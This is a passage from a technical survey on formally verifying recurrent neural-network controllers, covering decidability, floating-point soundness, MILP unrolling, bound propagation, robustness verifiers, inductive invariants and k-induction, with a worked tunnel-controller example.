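Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, work out how much precision matters for a related kind of network. A state-space model updates its memory by

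hₜ = G(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ),

where xₜ is now the network's input. The new memory is a linear function of the old one, and the nonlinear part comes afterwards, when the layer computes its output. They ask whether any input sequence makes the model output 1. If an output of 1 signals a broken rule, this is the safety question for an environment that may send any signals in any order.

| Restriction | Is there an input that produces output 1? |
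|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Precision growing with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits, diagonal G | PSPACE-complete (for six bits or more) |
| At most n steps, with n written in unary | NP-complete |

The undecidability proof uses a machine with two counters in place of a tape. The input encodes a supposed run of the machine, the memory tracks the counters by adding and subtracting 1, and the model checks each step for errors. After n steps a counter is at most n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store, so precision that grows logarithmically with the length of the run is enough for undecidability. The argument that finite precision makes the problem decidable holds only if the number of bits stays fixed however long the run.

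For fixed precision, Alsmann and Lange use a counting argument. A model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number has at most 2^(Ldb) memory states. In a long enough input, some memory state must occur twice, and cutting out the stretch between the two occurrences leaves a shorter input with the same result. So if any input produces output 1, one of length at most 2^(2Ldb) does. This bound gives a computable horizon, but for a single layer of 32 numbers with 32 bits each, it is 2^2048 steps.

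A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of working memory. The hardness proof translates temporal-logic formulas into state-space models that need only six bits per number, so reducing the precision does little to make verification easier in the worst case.

Even with a finite-precision controller, the unbounded question remains undecidable if τ is an exact model of the environment with real-valued positions and speeds. Such an environment can simulate a Turing machine whatever the controller does.

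### Proofs about real numbers, code with rounding

A second problem for the verifier is that the decidability theorem concerns exact arithmetic, while the running controller rounds after nearly every operation. The result can therefore depend on the precision used. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. The order of additions can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1.

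Verified networks have failed because of floating-point error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a pretrained network and a complete verifier, and efficiently found inputs that contradicted the verifier's claims of robustness (that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged). Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of operations of the machine that runs them. Every verifier they tested missed some of the harmful behaviour. This shows that a verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic can be unsound for the deployed program. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary networks fail, because these networks were designed to fool verifiers.

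Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but that only makes them sound for the network evaluated in exact real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues explain that a verifier based on interval bounds can bound what the deployed network computes if it follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed code. This requires a machine that always computes in the same order, which parallel hardware often doesn't.

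Verifying the code directly avoids the mismatch, but the tools for it are weak. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural-network code. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. The benchmark includes the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. Manino and colleagues also found that most of the tools had improved sharply after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

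These examples involve single decisions. In a recurrent controller the rounded hidden state goes into the next update, so errors can build up. Suppose the exact and rounded controllers receive the same inputs, one update multiplies an existing difference in h by at most L, and rounding adds at most ε. After t steps the difference is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

For version B, L is 0.9, so the difference never exceeds 10ε, however long the run. The difference can change the action only when the exact h is within 10ε of the threshold of 0.5. With L = 1 the bound grows in proportion to t, and with L above 1 it grows exponentially. Version A has L = 1, but its error is zero because it stores only 0 and 1, which floating point represents exactly.

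A proof for all time can also fail because it leaves no margin for error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, describe a robot at distance p from an obstacle that may choose any forward speed v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0, where T is the longest time before its next decision. In exact arithmetic, the robot never collides. But if p is almost 0, the slightest upward error in v causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because repeated small errors can still push the robot forward and it cannot reverse. The paper also reports a similar lack of margin in a published adaptive cruise control model that researchers had already proved safe.

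They fix this by proving safety for every error in the speed up to some bound δ. The robot must be able to reverse, and it must choose v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. A separate tool then generates fixed-point code whose output error provably stays within δ. The safety proof holds for the generated code over unlimited time, provided the model of the physical world is right. For a recurrent controller, the allowed error would also have to cover rounding in the hidden state, which is fed back at every step.

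## Checking a fixed number of steps by unrolling

For piecewise-linear systems, a verifier can decide any question about a fixed number of steps, given enough time. The standard method, unrolling, writes out one copy of the network and one of the environment for each step up to the horizon. The result contains no loop, so a constraint solver can search it for a run that breaks the rule. If no such run exists, the controller is safe up to the horizon. Unrolling can be slow. In the largest experiment described below, on a controller with 64 recurrent units, checking the tenth step takes six to ten minutes.

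### Two ways to unroll a network

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, introduced unrolling for recurrent controllers in a closed loop. Their controller has one recurrent layer,

hₜ = ReLU(V oₜ + R hₜ₋₁),

followed by an output layer. On a sequence of n observations, it computes the same function as a feed-forward network with one layer per step. However, a feed-forward network receives all its inputs at the first layer, while the recurrent network receives oₜ only at step t. The later observations therefore have to wait inside the network until their turn comes, and there are two ways to arrange this:

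- **Input on Start** multiplies every observation by V in the first layer. The products wait, and layer t adds V oₜ to R hₜ₋₁.
- **Input on Demand** passes the raw observations along. Layer t multiplies oₜ by V when it needs it.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that both constructions give the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of length n. This requires the waiting values to bypass the ReLUs, which would turn negative numbers into 0.

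The two networks compute the same function but differ in size. The test controller, which balances a pendulum, observes two numbers (angle and angular velocity) and has 16 hidden units, so a waiting observation occupies two places under Input on Demand and 16 under Input on Start. For an eight-step check, Akintunde and colleagues report 4,970 variables and a solving time of about 0.7 seconds with Input on Demand, compared with 11,130 variables and 240 to 693 seconds with Input on Start. They conclude that Input on Demand is faster in all cases, but in their results Input on Start is slightly faster in several two-step and three-step checks. For a controller with many inputs and few hidden units, Input on Start would produce the smaller network.

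### Turning the loop into linear constraints

The solver works on a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables can take any real value and others only whole numbers. Multiplying by a weight matrix is already linear, but a ReLU needs an extra variable. Suppose its input z lies between known bounds L < 0 and U > 0. The encoding adds a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, and describes the output y by four inequalities:

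- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ Uδ
- y ≤ z − L(1 − δ)

These constraints force y = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, and y = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0. Hosseini and colleagues write y = δz instead of the last two inequalities, which isn't linear because it multiplies two variables.

The solver doesn't try every combination of δ values in turn. It first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. In effect, this replaces the two straight pieces of the ReLU with a triangle whose upper edge is

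y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

The triangle contains every true pair (z, y) and some false ones. If this looser system has no violating run, the controller is safe up to the horizon. Otherwise the solver picks a δ, checks the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, and repeats. The closer L and U are to the true range of z, the smaller the triangle and the fewer cases the solver has to check.

The encoding also represents the environment as constraints. Akintunde and colleagues approximate the pendulum's motion with a ReLU network, which they encode like the controller. The controller outputs one score for pushing left and one for pushing right, and takes the action with the higher score, so another 0–1 variable records which score is higher. If the environment is non-deterministic, the encoding adds a bounded variable for each unknown influence, such as the wind.

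Finally, the verifier adds the negation of the property. In the pendulum example, the property is that after n steps the angle θ is greater than −ε, so the added constraint is θ ≤ −ε at step n. If the constraints have no solution, the property holds. If they have a solution, it is a complete run that the designer can replay. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, Akintunde and colleagues found a run that starts with the pendulum upright and at rest. The controller pushes in the same direction three times, and the angle reaches −0.046, just beyond the limit of about −0.045. The controller does nothing to correct the fall, so the designer can see what to retrain.

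A property of this form concerns only step n. The pendulum could exceed the limit at step 2 and be back within it by step 3. To show safety over a horizon, the verifier must check every step in it, either separately or in one larger problem.

### Version B of the tunnel controller

The tunnel example is small enough to write out in full. Let wₜ and cₜ be 0–1 variables for the warning and the all-clear. Let mₜ be 1 if the monitor is in its alert state after reading the signal at step t, and 0 if it is idle. Starting from h₀ = 0 and m₀ = 0, each step adds these constraints:

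- Signals: wₜ + cₜ ≤ 1.
- Controller: rₜ = ReLU(0.9hₜ₋₁ − cₜ) and hₜ = wₜ + ReLU(rₜ − wₜ).
- Monitor: mₜ ≥ wₜ, mₜ ≤ 1 − cₜ, mₜ ≥ mₜ₋₁ − cₜ and mₜ ≤ mₜ₋₁ + wₜ.

The controller breaks the rule at step t if mₜ = 1 and hₜ < 0.5. The monitor adds only one variable per step, so a rule about the past takes little more computation to check than a rule about a single step.

While a warning is outstanding, h is smallest when a single warning is followed by no further warnings, because another warning would reset h to 1. Six steps after the warning, h is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531, and the controller still waits. At the seventh step, h is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478, and the controller enters the tunnel.

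If the warning comes at step 1, version B violates the tunnel rule at step 8. A check with a horizon of seven steps therefore proves that version B obeys the rule for those seven steps, whatever the order of the signals, and a check with a horizon of eight steps finds the violation. Both results are correct, but the first cannot be used to predict the violation at step 8.

How soon the fault appears depends on a factor learned in training. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the controller would first enter too early 69 steps after the warning. With 0.999, it would take 693 steps. A better memory keeps the controller safe for longer, but a bounded check must then unroll more steps to find the fault.

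### Writing out the hidden state once per step

At step n, the controller's action depends on all the observations so far. Akintunde and colleagues handle this by adding a separate unrolling of length n for each step n. A check of k steps contains k unrollings, of lengths 1 to k, and the longer ones also carry more observations that have yet to be processed, so the variable counts they report grow with the cube of k.

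Most of this is repetition, because the unrolling for step 5 recomputes the hidden states that the unrolling for step 4 has already computed. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, remove it by giving the hidden state its own variables at each step. The constraint for step t is then simply

hₜ = ReLU(V oₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b),

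where hₜ₋₁ refers to variables that are already in the program. Each new step adds a fixed number of variables, so the program grows in proportion to the horizon. The encoding also allows several recurrent layers. Hosseini and Lomuscio contrast it with unrolling, by which they mean the 2019 construction, but it still writes out one copy of the network for each step.

The encoding is exact only if the constraints for different steps share variables. If a verifier computed the reachable environment states and the reachable hidden states separately, then allowed every combination, it would include pairs that never occur together, such as an outstanding warning with h = 0. The algorithm must also start from the initial states of the system. The pseudocode in the 2023 paper instead starts from the states that satisfy the property.

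A smaller program is still hard to solve, because each step adds as many ReLUs as before and the number of possible cases doubles with every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative.

### Propagating bounds through time

Before the solver starts, Hosseini and colleagues reduce the number of unknown signs with a fast calculation they call bound propagation through time. It starts with a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the environment's state and the hidden state, calculates the bounds after one step of the closed loop, and uses the results as the starting bounds for the next step. Together, the bounds define a box that contains every reachable state.

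To prove a property c·x ≤ d for every x in a box, the verifier must find the largest value of c·x over the box, using the upper bound of each entry with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each entry with a negative one. The algorithm as published is unsound because it tests only two corners, the one where every entry is at its lower bound and the one where every entry is at its upper bound. For example, suppose the property is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 and both entries lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm accepts the property because x₁ − x₂ is 0 at both tested corners, but x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives 1. The error does not affect limits on a single variable, such as an angle, and using the true maximum corrects it.

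The small network from the first section computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + the previous z), with inputs between 0 and 1. Interval bounds fail to prove z ≤ 2 at the third step, although z is always 0.

The triangle relaxation gives tighter bounds than intervals. For y₁, whose input lies between −1 and 1, the upper edge is y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, this allows y₁ to be 0.5 while y₂ is 0, so the error adds 0.5 to the upper bound on z at each step, instead of the 1 added with intervals. The relaxation proves z ≤ 2 for four steps but fails at the fifth.

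The exact calculation uses the interval bounds in another way. They show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂ and its ReLU needs no δ. Two cases remain for y₁:

- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁.
- If x₂ < x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂).

Neither expression can be positive. Since z starts at 0, it stays at 0, and the property holds at the third step and every later one.

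If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative, the program replaces the ReLU with its input, and if they show that the input is never positive, it replaces the ReLU with 0. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. Each replacement can halve the number of cases, so even bounds that are too loose to prove the property can remove much of the solver's work.

Bounds help less when the property depends on how two variables are related, as the tunnel rule does. If the only known bounds on w, c and h are 0 and 1, the box for the first step already includes a warning together with h = 0. Bound propagation alone therefore returns "unknown" at a horizon of one step, while the exact encoding proves the rule for a horizon of seven. A verifier could avoid this by checking each sequence of signals separately, but with three possible signals per step there are 2,187 sequences of length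 seven.

### How long the checks take

Hosseini and colleagues compare the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags in a varying wind. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units each and chooses either to fire one of three engines or to do nothing. The property is that the lander's tilt is below a limit of π/30, π/20 or π/10 at step t. The table gives the range of runtimes in seconds over the three tilt limits. The time limit was 10,000 seconds.

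| Step checked | 2019 encoding | 2023 encoding | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timed out | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timed out | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The biggest improvement came in 2023, from giving the hidden state its own variables. This makes a five-step check about 100 times faster than it is with the 2019 encoding.

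With its bounds and adaptive splitting, the 2025 method is between 3.5 and 4.1 times faster than the 2023 encoding at ten steps and about 1.5 times faster at five. It is roughly 60 times faster or more at one and two steps, where bound propagation proves the property without the solver. These runtimes don't quite support Hosseini and colleagues' description of the further gain as about an order of magnitude at the larger horizons. The claim does hold against the 2019 encoding, which the 2025 method beats by a factor of about 150 or more at five steps.

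Each figure covers only one step. For the π/30 limit, checking all ten steps one after another would take about 1,080 seconds (18 minutes). If the model uses the simulator's standard rate of 50 steps per second, those ten steps cover 0.2 seconds of flight.

The 2025 method's runtime grows by a factor of 8 to 11 when the number of steps increases from five to ten. In a separate experiment with two and four agents moving towards landmarks, the runtime grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. At such rates, a computer ten times faster could check only a few more steps in the same time.

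Runtimes also depend on the verdict. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one violating run, but to prove safety it has to rule out every possible violation. This probably explains why some of Akintunde and colleagues' eight-step pendulum checks finished sooner than the seven-step ones. A short runtime on an unsafe controller is a poor guide to how long a proof would take on a safe one.

### Longer horizons for very small networks

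Much longer horizons are possible when the network is tiny. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues unrolled a ReLU network with seven recurrent units for 110 steps in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*. The network imitates a laboratory task in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average. One property they tested was that the network answers correctly if the evidence at every step stays within a given range on one side. They tested 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each.

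Their verifier tracks the exact set of reachable hidden states as a collection of polytopes (shapes with flat faces). When a polytope crosses the point where a ReLU switches between its two linear pieces, the verifier splits it, so the number of polytopes can grow quickly. When there are too many, the verifier can enclose several in one larger polytope. If the larger polytope touches the unsafe region, the verifier goes back to the exact pieces and continues from there. This method settled 25 of the 30 ranges, against 23 with exact polytopes and simple interval bounds. A version that also looked for sets the network can't leave, which the next section covers, settled 27.

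The network was easier to verify than most controllers. Its first ten steps had constant inputs, so the verifier could compute them in advance, and no environment reacted to the network's output. Simple interval bounds were enough for 19 of the 30 ranges. In the ranges where the method failed, the polytopes acquired around 100,000 faces within 15 steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that deep unrolling is hard for exact methods because the number of neurons grows, and for approximate methods because errors accumulate.

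### When the dynamics are only approximate

The motion of a pendulum or a lander involves sines and cosines, which are not piecewise-linear, so Akintunde et al. and Hosseini et al. replace the dynamics with piecewise-linear approximations. However precise an approximation is, a proof about it applies to the original dynamics only if every run of the original is also a run of the approximation.

Suppose the dynamics contain sin θ and the angle θ stays between −0.2 and 0.2. In this range, θ differs from sin θ by less than 0.0014. Replacing sin θ with θ gives an accurate model, but its runs differ slightly from those of the original system. To include all the original runs, the verifier can use θ + e instead, where e may be any number between −0.0014 and 0.0014. A proof for this non-deterministic model also holds for the original dynamics, as long as the angle stays in the range. The verifier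 has to prove that too, or add linear pieces for larger angles.

Even over ten steps, a small error can matter if the controller chooses between separate actions, so the model needs the error term. If two actions have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the angle can switch the controller from pushing left to pushing right, and from then on the two runs differ by much more than the original error. The model with the error term includes both runs, so the proof covers the switch.

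The solver may find a violation in a run of the model that the original system can't follow. The designer can check this by replaying the same starting state and wind in a simulator that uses the original equations. If the rule still breaks, the violation is genuine.

### Robustness verifiers

Many tools that verify recurrent networks check robustness to small changes in a particular input sequence. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speech recogniser that classifies a recording as "stop" but might classify it as "go" if someone adds a little noise. The paper's tool, Prover, tries to prove that no noise below a given level causes this change. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) likewise certifies that the network misclassifies nothing in a region around a given input.

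*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier tool, shows the basic method. It encloses each curved function between two straight lines, then works backwards from the output to the inputs to get linear lower and upper bounds on each output score. If each input entry can change by at most ε, a linear function with weights w can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. Noise of at most ε cannot change the network's answer if the lower bound on the correct answer's score is above the upper bounds on all the other scores. The method can also limit noise to one step, for instance to test the effect of changing a single word in a sentence.

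These tools matter for controllers because they can handle LSTMs and GRUs, which the piecewise-linear encodings above can't represent exactly. The difficult parts are the LSTM's products, σ(x)·y and σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid. Each product depends on two variables, so its graph is a curved surface, and the verifier needs a plane below it and another above it. The same bounds work for a GRU, because its factor 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x). Ko and colleagues cover both LSTMs and GRUs, but Ryou and colleagues report that Ko's optimisation for finding the bounds is too slow for speech recognition.

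Prover finds its lower plane in four steps:

1. Compute an interval for x and an interval for y, which together form a rectangle.
2. Sample points in the rectangle and calculate the product at each one.
3. Use linear programming to find the plane that lies below all the sampled values with the smallest total gap.
4. Find the place in the rectangle where the plane rises furthest above the true surface, and lower the plane by that amount.

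Soundness depends on the last step, because a plane that lies below every sample can still rise above the surface between samples. The paper's worked example shows why this step is worth checking. It gives the plane 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01 as a lower bound for σ(x)·tanh(y) when x is between 0.4 and 1.6 and y is between −0.79 and 0.62. At x = 1.6 and y = −0.79, the plane is at −0.29 and the product is −0.55, so the plane as printed is not a lower bound. This may be a misprint and does not necessarily affect the software.

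Prover can also improve its bounds for the property being checked. It computes several valid planes for the same product and takes a weighted average, which is itself a valid bound. It then adjusts the weights to make the final proof as strong as possible. This reduces the over-approximation, but some always remains, so a failed proof still means "unknown".

An exact answer is possible for ReLU networks. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, represent the reachable hidden states as star sets. A star set contains every point reached by adding multiples of fixed vectors to a centre, where the multiples satisfy linear constraints. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only the centre and the vectors. Each new input is also a star set, and the method adds it by summing the centres and joining the lists of vectors and constraints.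 A ReLU whose input can have either sign splits a star in two. In tests on a small speaker-recognition network, one input produced 3 stars after 5 steps, 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, while several others never produced more than one. A faster, approximate mode uses the triangle instead of splitting.

The exact mode showed that a verifier's implementation can give wrong verdicts even when its method is sound in theory. RnnVerify, which relies on invariants, had reported that this network was robust for all 25 test inputs at every length from 2 to 20 steps, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 at 20 steps. When they raised the permitted noise from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported that all 25 were robust.

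### Why robustness is not closed-loop safety

A robustness proof fixes the input sequence in advance and allows small deviations from it. In a closed loop, the controller's actions determine what it observes next. If noise at step 3 makes a drone turn left instead of right, its observations at step 10 may be nothing like the original sequence, and the proof doesn't cover them, however small the noise was. The proof also covers only sequences close to the original, while a safety property must hold for every sequence the environment can produce.

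To cover the closed loop, a verifier has to pass the set of possible actions to a model of the environment and calculate the next set of observations from the resulting states. Zhang and Xu's reachability method does this for recurrent ReLU networks. Most work on neural control loops considers controllers without memory. For example, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, 2021) computes reachable sets for feed-forward controllers. Its results do not apply directly to recurrent controllers, which have a hidden state to track.

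Robustness also does not imply that the original decision was right. Version B of the tunnel controller breaks the rule when a warning is followed by seven steps without a signal. If noise changes each signal in this sequence by up to 0.001 at every step, the final h stays below 0.485, so the controller makes the same decision under every permitted disturbance. A robustness verifier could correctly certify this decision as robust, even though it is to enter the tunnel while the warning is still outstanding.

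## Proving safety for all time with inductive invariants

However many steps a verifier unrolls, its result stops at the horizon. An inductive invariant removes the horizon, and checking one takes only a single copy of the network. To prove that the closed loop is always safe, the verifier needs a set of states that meets three conditions:

- The set contains every initial state.
- No step leads out of the set, whatever the environment does.
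- Every state in the set is safe.

The first two conditions make the set an inductive invariant. Every run starts inside the set, and a run that is inside at one step is also inside at the next, so it never leaves. The third condition then makes every step of the run safe.

Every safe system has at least one such set, because the set of all its reachable states meets the three conditions. That set may be too complicated to write down, but a larger, simpler set also proves safety, provided no step leaves it and it contains no unsafe state.

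### An invariant for the tunnel controller

In version A of the tunnel controller, h stays the same when there is no signal. The monitor is in its alert state while a warning is outstanding. We consider the set of states in which the monitor is not in its bad state, and h is at least 0.5 if the monitor is in its alert state.

The initial state belongs to this set because the monitor starts in idle. There are three kinds of step to check:

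- After a warning, h is at least 1, so the controller waits. The monitor is in its alert state and h is above 0.5.
- After an all-clear, the monitor is in idle, where the set allows any h.
- With no signal, h doesn't change. If the monitor was in its alert state, h was at least 0.5 and still is, so the controller waits.

No step leaves the set, so version A satisfies the tunnel rule forever. The set also contains states that version A never reaches, such as h = 0.7 with a warning outstanding, but these do not invalidate the proof.

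Bounds on h alone would not prove safety. The range from 0 to 1 contains the initial state and no step leaves it, but it allows h = 0 while a warning is outstanding. From there, one step without a signal takes the controller into the tunnel. A narrower range has the same problem because it must still include 0, where h starts, and a range for h alone allows 0 together with every monitor state.

"The monitor is not in its bad state" is too weak on its own, even though it is true of every state that version A reaches. It also allows h = 0 with a warning outstanding, and one step from such a state can violate it. The invariant must relate the hidden state to the monitor and, in a larger example, to the environment.

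For version B, which multiplies h by 0.9 at each step without a signal, the same set fails the second condition. If h is 0.5 and a warning is outstanding, the next h is 0.45 and the controller enters. This failure alone doesn't show that version B is unsafe, because h can never equal 0.5 and some other set might have worked. But no set can work here, because the eight-step check found a real violation.

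Decay is not always fatal. Suppose a designer adds a small constant to the update, giving version C:

hₜ = max(wₜ, ReLU(0.9hₜ₋₁ + 0.06 − cₜ)).

After a warning, h now falls from 1 to 0.96, then 0.924, and approaches 0.6 without repeating a value. In exact arithmetic, a search that lists states one by one would never finish. But the set that worked for version A works here too, because for every h of at least 0.5, the next value, 0.9h + 0.06, is at least 0.51.

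Version C is overcautious, though. When no warning is outstanding, h drifts up from 0 towards 0.6, and from the 18th silent step the controller waits until the next all-clear.

### Checking an invariant and finding one

A verifier can check the second condition with the same mixed-integer encoding used for unrolling, but for only one step. It searches for a state inside the set and a signal that together lead to a next state outside the set. If the constraints have no solution, no step leaves the set. The mixed-integer program stays the same size however long the controller runs.

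Finding a suitable set is much harder. In principle, a program could list every set described by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients, joined by "and" and "or", and check each one. If every safe piecewise-linear system had an invariant of this form, the program could prove all of them safe. No sound method can do that, so some safe systems have no invariant of this form.

The task is simpler when the controller has no memory, because the invariant then only needs to describe the environment. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Zhou and Tripakis, uses inductive invariants to prove safety over an infinite horizon for systems in which only the environment has a state.

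In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio published what they describe as the first sound algorithm for verifying "always" properties of recurrent controllers. It tests whether the safe set is an invariant. It first computes a set containing every action the network might take on observations from safe states, then checks that taking any of those actions from any safe state leads to a safe state.

This is sound but discards which action the controller takes in which state. For example, a car might accelerate on an open road and brake near a wall. Both actions are in the computed set, so the algorithm also includes the case where the car accelerates near the wall, and it can't prove the car safe. The paper reports no experiments with the algorithm.

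### Guessing how fast the memory can grow

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, restrict the search to one simple form of invariant, a bound on each memory unit that grows in proportion to time. Their running example has one unit,

vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

with v starting at 0 and every input x between −3 and 3. The property is that v stays below 16 for five steps. It holds because v can grow by at most 3 per step, so it is at most 15.

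The method proves this without unrolling:

1. Guess a slope α, and suppose that just before step t the stored value is at most α(t − 1).
2. Build a "snapshot network", which replaces the memory unit with an ordinary input and adds one more input for the time t. It is a feed-forward network with one more neuron than the original, whatever the number of steps.
3. Check the guess. Assuming the stored value is at most α(t − 1), ask a feed-forward verifier whether the new value can exceed αt.
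4. Check the property. Under the same assumption, ask whether the output can reach 16 for some t between 1 and 5.
5. If the check in step 3 fails, the bound is too tight, so raise α. If the check in step 4 fails, the bound is too loose, so lower it. Binary search chooses the next value.

In the example, the guess passes its check if α(t − 1) + 3 ≤ αt, so α must be at least 3. The largest output the bound allows is 4α + 3, which is below 16 if α is below 3.25. Any slope with 3 ≤ α < 3.25 therefore proves the property. If the binary search ends without a suitable slope, either the property is false or its proof needs a different kind of invariant.

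When a layer has several memory units, changing one unit's bound can invalidate another's. In another of the paper's examples, the first unit adds the stored values of both units to an input of at most 3. If the bounds have slopes of 8 and 0, the check on the first unit's bound is 3 + 8(t − 1) ≤ 8t, which always holds. Raising the second slope to 2 changes the check to 3 + 10(t − 1) ≤ 8t, which fails from the fourth step on. (Jacoby and colleagues say it fails within the example's three steps, but at the third step it still holds, since 23 ≤ 24.)

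Jacoby and colleagues therefore choose all the slopes in a layer together, using a mixed-integer program that minimizes the gaps between upper and lower bounds. The program needs constraints for every time step, but only for one layer at a time. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the property, the method requires tighter slopes and solves the program again. It works through the layers in order, using the bounds on earlier layers to find bounds on later ones.

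The running time of the RnnVerify tool depends much less on the number of steps than that of unrolling. On a small network, RnnVerify answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while the 2019 unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

The main experiment used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with one or two recurrent layers of two, four or eight memory units. Each of the 25 test inputs was a set of 40 numbers repeated at every step, and noise could change each number by up to 0.01. The experiment tested whether this noise could lift the second-ranked speaker above the first at the last step, for inputs 2 to 20 steps long. It did not check the other 18 speakers.

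RnnVerify reported a proof for 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and left the other 931 undecided. The median runtime was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The tool spent 85% of its time checking guessed invariants. These proofs warrant some caution because Tran and colleagues later found counterexamples for RnnVerify.

The proof rate fell as the sequences got longer because the linear bounds keep growing, while the actual values in the network usually level off. This is also why the method doesn't prove safety for all time. A bound with a positive slope eventually passes any fixed limit, and an upper bound with slope 0 would mean that the memory never rises above its starting value of 0. RnnVerify offers a bounded check that needs less computation, and its experiments have no closed loop, since the network's outputs never affect its inputs.

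### Looking back more than one step

A property can be true at every step and still fail the one-step check because of states that never occur. One remedy is to assume more about the recent past. In k-induction, the verifier checks two things:

- No run from an initial state breaks the property in the first k steps.
- No sequence of k consecutive safe states, starting anywhere, leads to an unsafe state.

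With k = 1, this is the ordinary test of whether the safe set is an inductive invariant. Version A of the tunnel controller fails that test in the state where h = 0 and a warning is outstanding. It passes with k = 2, and nobody has to guess a relation between h and the monitor. Suppose a warning is outstanding after a safe step. The controller must have waited at that step, so h was at least 0.5. Unless an all-clear arrives at the next step, h stays the same or rises with a new warning, so the controller waits again.

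But k-induction can fail for every k. Suppose version A has a second memory entry g, which starts at 0 and keeps its value at each step, and the controller enters when h − g is below 0.5. Since g is always 0, the controller behaves as before. However, the verifier may start from a state with g = 1 and no warning outstanding. From there, any number of safe steps can pass without a warning before one comes and the controller enters. To rule this out, someone has to add the invariant that g is 0.

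*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied k-induction to trained controllers with a tool called whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between a bounded search for violations and an attempted k-induction proof, and increases k by one whenever both are inconclusive. The method can also prove "eventually" properties by showing that every sequence of k consecutive steps contains a good state.

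The main example is Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora's network is feed-forward, with a single hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. Its memory comes from its 30 inputs, which are three statistics about the connection for each of the last ten steps.

whiRL 2.0 proved that if excellent conditions persist, Aurora always eventually raises its sending rate. This took a few seconds with k = 2. The matching property, that persistently poor conditions eventually make it lower the rate, took k = 5 and about 4.5 hours. For Pensieve, a controller that chooses video resolutions, the tool proved with k = 1 that it lowers the resolution in poor conditions before the download finishes. That proof took about 20 minutes and assumes four-second video segments that take between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

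A sliding window suits k-induction better than a hidden state does. Each input is a known past measurement, so the verifier can require two consecutive windows to agree wherever they overlap. Amir and colleagues also treat every window as a possible starting point, because a congestion controller should recover from any conditions. A hidden state has no such overlap rule, and many of the hidden states that a k-induction proof must start from may be infeasible, like g = 1 above.

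Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate even in excellent conditions. whiRL 2.0 can also use binary search to find a limit on how large such a decrease can be. The limit covers every window with statistics in the given range, so it applies at every step of an endless run.

### Computing invariants from the smallest or the largest set

Hosseini and colleagues compute candidate invariants from the system itself, in two ways that run side by side.

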